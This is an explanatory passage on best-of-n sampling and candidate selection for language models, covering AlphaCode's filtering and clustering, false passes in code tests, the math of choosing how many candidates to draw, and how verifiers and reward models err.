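Further training can have a similar effect. When reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, it makes other answers less likely. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on each of two invented problems, so that its coverage with ten draws is 97%. Training then raises the success rate to 80% on one problem but lowers it to 2% on the other, where it favours a wrong answer. The average success rate of one draw rises from 30% to 41%, but average coverage with ten draws falls from 97% to 59%. A developer who measured only single answers would see an improvement, even though best-of-n had become less useful.

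The prompt also affects how varied the candidates are. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had language models propose methods for scientific tasks, drew 112 proposals per model and task, and used another language model to group those that expressed the same idea. They report originality on a logarithmic scale, from which group sizes can be calculated. With their baseline prompt, "no-domain", originality averaged 0.598, so a typical proposal belonged to a group of about seven. With their own prompt and the same full description of the task, it averaged 0.926, or a group of about 1.4. AlphaCode also varied its prompts at random to get more varied programs.

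### Giving the generator less information

Xu and colleagues suspected that a detailed task description leads a model towards familiar methods. They tested this with five models from the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families on 12 tasks in biology, astrodynamics, machine learning and neuroscience, such as planning a spacecraft's trajectory or forecasting neural activity. Claude Opus 5 wrote summaries of each task that revealed different amounts of the full description. The generator read one of these summaries, searched the scientific literature and proposed an idea, along with a paper that supported it. A later stage read the full description and turned the idea into code, which an evaluation program ran and scored.

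They measured creativity with Simonton's formula. They grouped similar proposals to measure originality. Utility was a candidate's improvement over the task's baseline, divided by the largest improvement any candidate achieved. To assess non-obviousness, a language model read the full task and the idea and judged how strongly existing knowledge suggested the idea would work.

| Measure | Limited information | Full information |
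|---|---|---|
| Creativity, mean of top 1% | 0.530 ± 0.043 | 0.462 ± 0.045 |
| Utility, mean of top 1% | 0.571 ± 0.041 | 0.524 ± 0.043 |
| Originality, mean of all | 0.955 ± 0.002 | 0.926 ± 0.004 |
| Non-obviousness, mean of all | 0.713 ± 0.012 | 0.609 ± 0.015 |

The ranges are standard errors. Less information clearly made the proposals more varied and less obvious. The evidence that it made the best ones more creative or more useful is weaker, because those differences are not much larger than the standard errors. Both conditions used the same models and tasks, so a paired comparison might be more conclusive. Looking at the top 1% makes sense if a system will return only one candidate, but the user benefits only if the tester can pick out a candidate from that group.

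The non-obviousness score is the weakest part of the measurement. A generator that has seen less of the task may propose ideas less connected to it, and a judge may rate them as less obvious for that reason alone. Xu and colleagues checked the judge against five researchers at PhD level, who rated 150 proposals that had all beaten the best existing baseline. The judge's scores correlated moderately with theirs (0.56). The researchers also rated the limited-information proposals as less obvious (3.64 on a five-point scale) than those from a prompt that asked for analogies (2.97). This comparison supports the method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of withholding information.

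"Blind" in this experiment means having little information about the task, which is a fourth sense of the word. The generator still favours plausible ideas because of its training, so it is not blind to which ideas are likely to succeed. Withholding part of the description is closest to lowering Simonton's v, since a generator with less information about a problem has less basis for favouring the ideas that will work.

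Less guidance for the generator leaves more work for selection, and running every proposal can be expensive. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a selector on 40,733 earlier proposals for the same 12 tasks and their measured results. They trained it to score the top 5% above the rest rather than to predict each result accurately. When the selector discarded the lower-scoring half of 5,783 other proposals, it kept 82% of the top 5% by utility, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. Language models that were only prompted to judge the proposals kept fewer of the best ones, even when given four similar proposals and their results as examples.

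Adding both the limited information and the selector to SimpleTES, an existing system that searches over many rounds, raised its final scores on all five tasks tested. On anomaly detection, for example, the score rose from 0.629 to 0.679. The selector still lost nearly a fifth of the best proposals, and it depended on thousands of tested answers to the same tasks, which a system does not have when a user asks a new question.

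## Testing by running the candidate: AlphaCode and false passes

Testing a program by running it needs no trained selector or human judge, and it takes little enough compute to repeat for a million candidates. But a set of tests rarely covers every case. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small code model, wrote a version that also cuts off everything after the decimal point. The standard tests for this problem use only whole numbers, so the program passes them, but it returns the wrong answer for any list that contains 2.5. A wrong candidate that passes is a *false pass*. The harm from false passes depends on the problem and on how many candidates the system draws.

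### From a million programs to ten

DeepMind built AlphaCode for programming competitions, where contestants get a written problem with one or more worked examples of input and output. The competition's server runs each submitted program on a larger set of hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all. Wrong submissions carry a penalty. To imitate this penalty, Li, Choi and colleagues limited AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022).

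AlphaCode uses language models trained on public code from GitHub and then on human submissions to about 13,000 competition problems. The largest had 41 billion parameters. AlphaCode tackles a new problem in four steps.

1. It draws up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Each prompt includes topic tags chosen at random from the 50 most popular and a random difficulty rating, because the real tags and ratings are not available during a contest. The temperature is fairly high, although a wide range of temperatures gave similar results.
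2. It runs every program on the worked examples and discards those that fail. This removes about 99% of them.
3. A second model, trained to write test inputs from problem descriptions, produces new inputs. The system runs the remaining programs on these and puts programs that give the same outputs in the same cluster.
4. It submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, until it has made ten submissions. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it goes back to the largest and takes another program.

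On average, 0.73% of the 41-billion-parameter model's samples passed the worked examples, so a million samples left about 7,300 programs to choose from. The number varied greatly between problems, and on 8% of them no sample passed.

The prompt contains the worked examples used to test the candidates, so the model could in principle write a program that handles only those inputs. The hidden tests are a stricter check, but AlphaCode can use them only ten times.

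### Why the largest cluster is often right

The third step has inputs but no correct outputs, so it can show only which programs produce the same outputs. Li and colleagues found that taking the clusters from largest to smallest worked best. They suggest this is because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike.

Suppose that 1,000 programs pass the worked examples but only 30 are right. Ten random picks would include a right one 26% of the time. If the problem has one correct output for each input, the 30 right programs form a single cluster. If the 970 wrong programs are split evenly among 200 different mistakes, each mistake forms a cluster of about five. The first submission, taken from the largest cluster, is then correct.

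Choosing from the largest cluster stops working when many programs share a mistake. If 300 of them fail to handle the same special case, they form the largest cluster and the first submission fails. AlphaCode would still solve the problem with its second submission, but a system limited to one answer would not. Majority voting has the same weakness. Clustering also fails to separate correct programs from incorrect ones if the generated inputs never include the case on which they differ.

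### What filtering and clustering achieved

Li and colleagues measured how often the 41-billion-parameter model solved a problem when allowed ten submissions per problem. Their validation set had 117 problems, all published after the training data.

| Programs drawn per problem | Filtering only | Filtering and clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
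| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

The solve rate rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. With clustering, the first two tenfold increases each added five or six percentage points, and the last added 2.4. Sampling 100,000 programs with clustering did about as well as sampling a million without it. On a separate test set, AlphaCode solved 29.6% of the problems with up to 100,000 programs for each.

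When Li and colleagues removed the filter and submitted ten programs at random, drawing more samples made no difference. This is to be expected, since ten random picks from a million samples are no better than ten samples. Filtering and clustering made the extra samples useful, but the solve rate was still far below that of a perfect selector.

With a million samples, AlphaCode generated at least one program that passed the worked examples on 92% of the problems, but it solved only 34%. So on more than half of the problems, it found programs that passed the worked examples, but every program it submitted failed the hidden tests.

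The team also simulated entering AlphaCode in ten contests held in December 2021 on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. Its average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle, and it used an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit of ten submissions per problem, its average rank rose to the top 48.8%, but it used an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

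These results depend on having ten chances. AlphaCode succeeds if any of its ten programs passes the hidden tests, so those tests act as a second, better tester. A user who asks for one program has no such help. Li and colleagues also list results for a version of Codex that submitted only one program per problem, using introductory problems from a collection called APPS. It solved 4.1% with one sample. With 1,000 samples filtered on the worked examples, it solved 22.8%, while coverage was 25.0%. The filter therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the possible improvement. However, the hidden tests in APPS were poor, so some programs that passed them were wrong.

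### How many "solved" problems were really solved

Researchers usually treat the hidden tests as the measure of true quality, so a false pass makes a system look better than it is. To find out how common false passes were, Li and colleagues chose 50 problems per dataset that their one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved, and examined one passing program for each problem by hand.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs drawn per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
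|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% |
| CodeContests, improved tests | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% |

HumanEval is Chen and colleagues' problem set for Codex, and CodeContests is AlphaCode's own dataset. Li and colleagues added tests to CodeContests by making small changes to existing inputs, such as increasing a number or swapping characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also removed problems that had too few tests or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always printed "YES" could pass some of these. The fall from 62% to 4% is therefore partly due to removing the problems with the weakest tests.

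The 4% figure comes from two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 14%. Another 42% of the passing programs were correct but too slow for a real contest. The contest rankings don't have these problems, because Codeforces ran its own full tests.

A system answering a new question can't improve its tests this way, because it is still searching for one correct solution and doesn't have 30 to compare.

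Li and colleagues note that drawing fewer samples and using easier problems tend to lower the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both effects follow from simple probability.

### What happens as the number of candidates grows

Consider one problem. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct and passes the tests, and q the chance that it is wrong and passes. Suppose the system draws candidates one at a time and returns the first that passes. For the i-th candidate to be returned and correct, the first i − 1 must fail and the i-th must be a correct pass, which has probability

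(1 − p − q)^(i − 1) × p.

Adding this up for i = 1 to n gives the chance that the system returns a correct answer within n tries:

p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and only this part depends on n. Any answer the system returns is correct with probability p/(p + q), whether it came from the first draw or the thousandth. Iyengar proves that the same formula holds if the system draws all n candidates first and picks at random among those that pass.

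As with the Popperian creature's inner test, sampling more candidates for a single problem makes it more likely that one will pass, but doesn't change the chance that a passing program is correct, p/(p + q). AlphaCode's first submission could be more reliable than this because clustering chooses among the passing programs by comparing them with each other.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) analyse the same procedure in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. They show that it takes 1/(p + q) draws on average to get an accepted answer, and that the improvement over a single draw is proportional to the difference between the rates at which right and wrong candidates pass.

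Reliability does depend on n for a mixture of problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, and half are hard, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.02. Assume every correct candidate passes, so coverage depends only on p.

| n | Coverage | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | No answer | Share of returned answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 1.5% | 73% | 94% |
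| 10 | 50% | 49% | 10% | 40% | 83% |
| 100 | 55% | 51% | 43% | 6% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 51% | 49% | 0% | 51% |

At n = 1, nearly all the passing candidates are for easy problems, where 98% of passes are correct. By n = 10 the system has answered almost every easy problem, so nearly all further answers are for hard ones, where only one pass in 21 is correct. Going from 10 to 100 candidates adds almost twenty wrong answers for each extra right one. Reliability falls because a larger share of the answers is for hard problems, not because the tests get worse.

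Testing still helps with the hard problems. An accepted answer is right 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single untested candidate. But a user who knows the system is usually reliable and sees a program pass would trust that program far too much.

In this example, the number of problems solved never falls as n increases, but failures shift from no answer to a wrong answer. Whether more candidates are harmful therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0, the average score per problem is 0.24 at n = 1, peaks at 0.42 at n = 5 and falls to 0.08 at n = 100.

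### Weak models and costly mistakes

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects in 2024 on HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the tester, then checked whether passing programs were really correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions with many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

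The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This limits what a weak model can achieve by trying repeatedly. If 80% of its passing programs are correct, and a stronger model is right 85% of the time on its first try, the weaker model can't match it even with unlimited samples. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests.

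They also penalized false passes. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the benefit of a right program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even assuming free computation. At high enough penalties, the best number was zero, because the expected penalty from a false pass outweighed the expected benefit of a right answer.

To explain why reliability fell with more attempts, they used a model of easy and hard tasks much like the example above. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, they classed 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy and 42% as hard. Llama wrote a correct program on 87% of tries at the easy tasks and 13% at the hard ones. They assumed that all correct programs and a quarter of incorrect ones pass the tests. Then one attempt per task produces a correct program 56% of the time, and 84% of the programs that pass are correct.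 With unlimited attempts, every task gets a program that passes, but only 72% of those programs are correct.

The best number of attempts varied more than these averages suggest. The share of wrong answers rose sharply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so more attempts were worthwhile, especially when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They used tests written by people, which a system answering a new question seldom has. Tests written by a language model may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

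False passes also followed instructions less often than correct programs did when the team asked for a particular naming style, a limit on line length or comments on each line. The team examined ten false passes in detail and found ordinary logical errors, unhandled special cases and code that was too slow for large inputs. The task description was ambiguous about some of the special cases, so a few programs that the team counted as wrong may have been based on reasonable interpretations.

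The models in this study are now old, and *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes both benchmarks as saturated. The study's numbers matter less now than the condition under which a weak model cannot catch up, which follows from the definition of p and q.

### A later result that seems to disagree

In October 2026, Iyengar reported that the false-positive rate on HumanEval rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation across 17 models was 0.97, and he found the same pattern on MBPP and CodeContests. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they had found more false positives from weaker models.

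The two studies use the same name for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is q/(p + q). Iyengar measured the chance that a wrong program passes, which is q divided by the share of all programs that are wrong. Their results can both be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, 31% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though more of them slip through as a share.

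A likely reason is that when a strong model writes a wrong program, it is often nearly right and fails only in rare cases, while many of a weak model's wrong programs fail on any input. If the generator is replaced with a better one and the tests stay the same, the share of wrong answers may fall, but the tests will catch a smaller proportion of the mistakes that remain.

Iyengar reused the samples that Stroebl and colleagues had published for HumanEval and MBPP, so the agreement on those benchmarks is not independent confirmation. He did more new work for CodeContests, running 80,403 programs on both the public tests and the full tests. On most of those problems no wrong programs passed the public tests, but on a few problems many did, so an average false-pass rate describes few individual problems well.

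His main refinement concerns testers that give scores. He compared the wrong answers that a large and a small Llama model gave to mathematics problems, using 19 reward models, each with a fixed pass mark. The larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When he adjusted the pass marks so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, the difference disappeared. The reward models had scored all of the larger model's answers more highly, right or wrong. An operator can correct for this by adjusting the pass mark, which a fixed set of program tests doesn't have.

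### Deciding how many candidates to draw

Iyengar's formula also implies that the number of right answers lost to false passes is at most n times the average value of q. If one candidate in 10,000 is a false pass, a system can treat its tests as nearly perfect when it draws ten candidates, but not when it draws 100,000.

A system that treats all passing candidates alike gains nothing by continuing after one passes. In simulations on CodeContests, stopping at that point gave about the same success rate and used 5–25% less of the budget. Reallocating the unused budget to still-unanswered problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

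Rejecting correct answers matters most when n is small. In another of Iyengar's comparisons, an AI agent tried to repair real software faults and a language model checked its patches. With one attempt per fault, the agent fixed 32.5% of the faults when every patch was returned, but only 25.1% when patches had to pass the check first. The check rejected some correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

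Checking each candidate several times helps only if the extra checks reduce false passes relative to correct ones. Iyengar compared one judgement by a language model with a majority vote of nine, using a pool of eight different judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the majority accepted wrong answers 5% more often than a single judge and right answers only 3% more often, so the extra checks did not help. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64.

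Iyengar recommends measuring p and q on a small sample of problems with known answers before deciding how many candidates to draw. His method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The sample must resemble the problems and models in actual use, and the method's formula assumes that candidates for a given problem are independent.

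### What came after AlphaCode

AlphaCode 2, which DeepMind described in 2023, kept the same basic design. According to Samadi and colleagues, the system sampled more than a million programs per problem, then filtered, clustered and ranked them to choose ten. It did better than 85% of Codeforces participants.

OpenAI used a similar approach at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition. The contest had six problems worth 100 points each, with a limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's system, o1-ioi, used a *reasoning model*, which produces a long working text before its answer. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and selected among them with a complex strategy designed by people. *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, a blog post by the former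 IOI medallist Saengja, gives the system's score as 213 with 50 submissions and 362 with 10,000. The second score was enough for a gold medal, but it depended on using the official tests thousands of times.

OpenAI later tested a newer model, o3, on the same problems. It sampled only 1,000 programs per problem, used a much simpler selection method and passed the gold threshold with 50 submissions. Saengja gives the score as 396. OpenAI credits large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to evaluate and refine its programs while reasoning. Much of the generating and testing therefore happened while o3 was producing each candidate. The result does not cleanly test whether external selection still helps, because o3 was also a stronger model and the team still chose 50 programs from 1,000.

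OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose reasoning models in the 2025 IOI, with no special training for the event. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the system stayed within the 50-submission limit and finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human participants. OpenAI has not published how it selected its submissions.

Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA did publish their method, GenCluster. They used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose parameters OpenAI has released, to generate 5,000 programs for each part of each 2025 IOI problem. Like AlphaCode, GenCluster groups programs by their outputs on generated inputs. The model also writes 100 programs that check whether those inputs are valid, and GenCluster keeps an input only if at least 75% of them accept it.

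GenCluster differs most in how it ranks the clusters. It takes one program from each cluster, usually the one with the longest reasoning, and matches it against programs from ten other clusters chosen at random. The language model picks the better program in each match, and clusters with more wins rank higher. Samadi and colleagues compared this ranking with simpler methods, allowing each method up to 50 submissions per problem.

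| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random programs | 300 |
| Programs with the longest reasoning | 277 |
| Largest clusters first | 300 |
| Clusters whose outputs are most common overall | 314 |
| Tournament, random program from each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament, program with the longest reasoning from each cluster | 447 |

The last score was enough for a gold medal. AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest cluster did no better here than choosing at random. One possible reason is that GenCluster does not first filter programs on the worked examples, so its clusters include many programs that AlphaCode would have discarded. Another is that correct programs are rare on problems this hard, so a common mistake can easily produce a larger cluster than they do.

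GenCluster's score rose from 332 to 447 when it went from 50 to 5,000 programs for each part of a problem. The best score available among the programs rose faster, so the system lost more points in selection as it drew more candidates.

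## Testing by learned judgement: verifiers and reward models

Most questions have no tests to run. No program can check whether a summary is fair or an argument is sound, so developers train a model to judge the candidates. Even GenCluster, whose candidates were programs it could run, did much better when a language model compared them. A model trained to judge can score any text, but it relies on patterns learned from examples, and a wrong answer may fit those patterns better than a right one.

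### How developers make a learned tester

A *reward model* learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Developers take a language model, make it put out a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y, and train it to give the chosen answer the higher number. They usually assume that the chance of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the scores:

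P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A difference of zero means a 50% chance, a difference of one means 73%, and a difference of two means 88%. If people chose y_w over y_l, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses this logistic loss with an added regularisation term. The logistic loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one, so training pushes the scores towards people's choices. The logistic loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Scores on different prompts are therefore not comparable. This is harmless in best-of-n, which compares answers to the same prompt, but it makes a fixed pass mark unreliable.

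An *outcome verifier* is trained on individual answers labelled right or wrong, and estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Labelling takes little effort when software can compare each final answer with a known one. But the labels cover only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as right.

A *process verifier* scores each step of the working, so it can give a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer only because two mistakes cancel out. Training it requires a label for every step. People can supply the labels by reading the working, or software can estimate them by continuing from each step many times and counting how often the final answer is right. To score a whole solution, the system combines the step scores, for example by taking the lowest. Process verifiers also make mistakes. *Whether or Where?* (Gui,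 Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that corrupted steps can keep a high score if they are fluent.

A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It may need only a prompt, with no special training. It can redo a calculation, whereas the other kinds produce a score directly. It takes more computation, because each verdict requires generating another text.

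### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built the outcome verifier that later work usually starts from. They first paid people to write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems with worked solutions, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. When other workers solved a sample again, their answers differed from the original ones on 1.7% of the problems, which the team took as an estimate of how many were faulty or ambiguous.

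As a baseline, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the human solutions and let each model give one answer per test problem. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6%. Extrapolating from the trend across model sizes, the team estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% this way, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model.

They trained the verifier in three steps.

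1. Fine-tune a generator for two passes through the training problems.
2. Draw 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a separate model on these labelled solutions for one pass.

The verifier chose among 100 solutions to each problem at test time. The team stopped training the generator after two passes because more training raised the chance that a single solution was correct but lowered the chance that at least one of 100 was.

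The verifier predicted after every token whether the solution would be correct. This worked better than a single prediction at the end, perhaps because it encouraged the verifier to judge the reasoning and not just memorise final answers. Every prediction was still trained on whether the final answer was correct, so this was not a process verifier.

With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain to making the model about 30 times larger. With too little training data, the verifier brought no benefit. In announcing the work, OpenAI reported that its system was nearly twice as accurate as fine-tuned GPT-3 and scored 55% on a test on which a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

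The method allowed a smaller model but did not reduce computation per question. If computation per answer is proportional to the number of parameters, generating 100 answers with the small model takes over three times as much computation as generating one with the large model, before any scoring.

Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that get very high scores. In one of their example problems, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The small verifier's top choice out of 100 solutions gave Jeff 400 dollars.

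Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the final answer improved results. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

The team also varied the sizes of the two models separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They inferred that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell solutions apart, rather than checking them thoroughly.

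### Recent verifiers

As of 2026, verifiers can do far better than majority voting on some tasks. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* tests one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles where the 32 candidates included both correct and incorrect ones, majority voting chose an incorrect candidate 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the verifier.

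A verifier can also do better by considering several candidates together. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) compares a trained verifier of this kind with GenSelect, a method that prompts a language model to pick the best of a group. Both chose among 16 answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The trained verifier scored 46.2% on AIME, an American mathematics contest, against 35.6% for GenSelect. It also scored higher on the other four sets of problems, though by only 2.3 percentage points on MATH. GenSelect used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as its judge, so the result may not apply to larger generative verifiers.

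Returning only the top-scoring solution is still unreliable. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that best-of-128 was on average more than ten percentage points less accurate than weighted majority voting, in which each solution's vote for its final answer is weighted by the verifier's score. This agrees with Cobbe and colleagues' result from voting among the top solutions.

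A verifier can beat the majority vote without selecting well. If it can solve 70% of the problems by itself and the vote gets 60%, it can win by ignoring the candidates' reasoning and returning whichever candidate matches its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates these effects for five verifiers on questions about videos. The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidates, but whether a verifier beat the vote depended first on how much room for improvement the vote left. The largest reported gain from selection itself was 7.94 percentage points, on the TempCompass test, using different models as verifier and generator.

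### When judging is easier than answering

Verification helps most when it takes less skill than generation. A model that writes a solution token by token has to get every step right, and an early mistake usually ruins the rest. A verifier evaluates the whole solution and can reject it for a single visible error. In Countdown the difference is large, because finding the right combination of numbers takes a search while checking it takes one calculation. Best-of-n may not even need a proper check, because the verifier only has to rank a right candidate above the wrong ones, and it can sometimes do that using a feature that usually accompanies mistakes.

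Judging an answer is no easier than producing it if the answer leaves out the work that a judge would check. If a candidate in the cinema example consists only of "£28", the verifier has to work out the price itself. Omissions are also hard to judge. To notice that a program fails on an empty list, a judge has to think of empty lists, which the programmer failed to do. Checking a factual claim may require knowledge that neither the generator nor the verifier has.

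### Where the errors come from

When there are many candidates, accepting wrong answers usually does more harm than rejecting right ones. For a pass-or-fail tester, the formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) has the same limit as the earlier formula for false passes. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the returned answer is right approaches the share of accepted candidates that are right. If 30% of candidates are right and the tester misjudges 20% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the limit is 63%. Halving the share of right answers it rejects raises the limit to 66%, while halving the share of wrong answers it accepts raises it to 77%. Another right candidate can often replace one that was rejected, but no later step catches a wrong answer that passes.

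Whether developers can reduce these errors depends on their cause.

| Source of error | More training data | Averaging several testers | An independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Helps | Helps most | Helps if combined with the first |
| Preference for surface features | Helps only if the data contradict the preference | Helps little if all share the preference | Helps if it lacks the preference |
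| Unfamiliar answers | Helps if the data include such answers | Helps partly | Helps if it knows such answers |
| Mistakes shared with the generator | Helps if the labels come from outside | Helps little if all are similar models | Helps most |

Some of the random noise in a learned tester's scores comes from its training labels, which record people's choices between pairs of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two answers' scores differ by one point, people choose the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time. The effect of these choices averages out over many comparisons. Chance differences between training runs also add noise, and averaging the scores of nine testers with independent errors cuts the standard deviation of this noise to a third.

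A preference for surface features does not average out. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained overrated long summaries, and a tester that rewards confident wording or neat layout would make the same kind of mistake as the tester that chose the £20 answer. If labellers favour long or confident answers, more of their labels will only strengthen the preference. Pairs where the shorter or more hesitant answer is better would counteract it. *Selecting or Solving?* also found that weak verifiers relied on an answer's position in the list rather than on the video.

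An experiment by Gui and colleagues suggests that a tester can learn a lot from the answer alone. They had reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. One model, Skywork, ranked right answers above wrong ones 81% of the time, and 79% of the time when they masked the question. Some of its accuracy without the question may be legitimate, since worked solutions often restate the question and contain visible mistakes. Its accuracy fell to 64% when they paired the answers with the wrong questions, so it did use the question when it had one.

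Testers also judge poorly when the input is unlike their training data. In the same experiment, a second reward model, Tulu, had an accuracy of 74% with the question and 70% with the question masked. When the team supplied the answer alone, which also changed the chat format, accuracy fell to 58%, so the unfamiliar format probably caused much of the drop. A large n can create a similar problem because it produces rare answers that the training data may not include. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on 100 solutions per problem but searched through as many as 3,200. Several testers trained on the same data would all be unreliable on such answers, although their errors might differ enough for averaging to remove some of the error.

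The tester and the generator make the same mistakes when they have learned the same misconception. Testers can also share mistakes with each other, as Iyengar's language-model judges did. But some similarity between generator and tester can be useful. Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results when they built the verifier from the generator instead of the original GPT-3 model. They suspect that a verifier works better when it models the text the generator produces.

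Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier cannot reveal which wrong answers it accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with a fixed verifier, and the reasoning also applies to selection. If the verifier accepts the same answers whether all of them are right or some are wrong, its records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of those records can distinguish them. Finding the errors requires checking some of the accepted answers independently.

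### Accuracy on pairs and accuracy at the top

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by how often it prefers the better answer in a set of pairs. For n = 2, this is exactly the right measure. Let p be the chance that a candidate is right and a the chance that a right candidate outscores a wrong one. The system returns a right answer if both candidates are right, or if one is right and wins, so going from one candidate to two changes accuracy by

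p² + 2p(1 − p)a − p = p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

A second candidate therefore helps whenever a is above one half, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) note in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. With many candidates, the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers get the highest scores.

Suppose a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, except that it gives its highest scores to a bad kind of answer that makes up 1% of what the generator produces. A random pair includes one of these answers only 2% of the time, so pair accuracy is at least 98%, and the fault would barely affect the accuracy measured on typical pairs. But best-of-n returns a bad answer whenever at least one candidate is bad, which happens 10% of the time with ten candidates, 47% with 64 and 98% with 400.

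Wen and colleagues tested how well pair accuracy predicts the results of selection. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold standard, with each of the other nine as a proxy for it, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the achievable improvement the proxy delivered. If the average candidate has a gold score of 2, selecting by the gold model yields 5 and selecting by the proxy yields 4, the proxy delivers two-thirds of the improvement. The shortfall is the *policy regret*.

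Higher pair accuracy generally went with better selection (the rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning), but models with similar accuracy could differ considerably in regret. Best-of-n results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code pairs. The reward models differed mainly because of randomly reversed labels, so the experiment is less informative about systematic preferences, which could make accuracy a worse guide.

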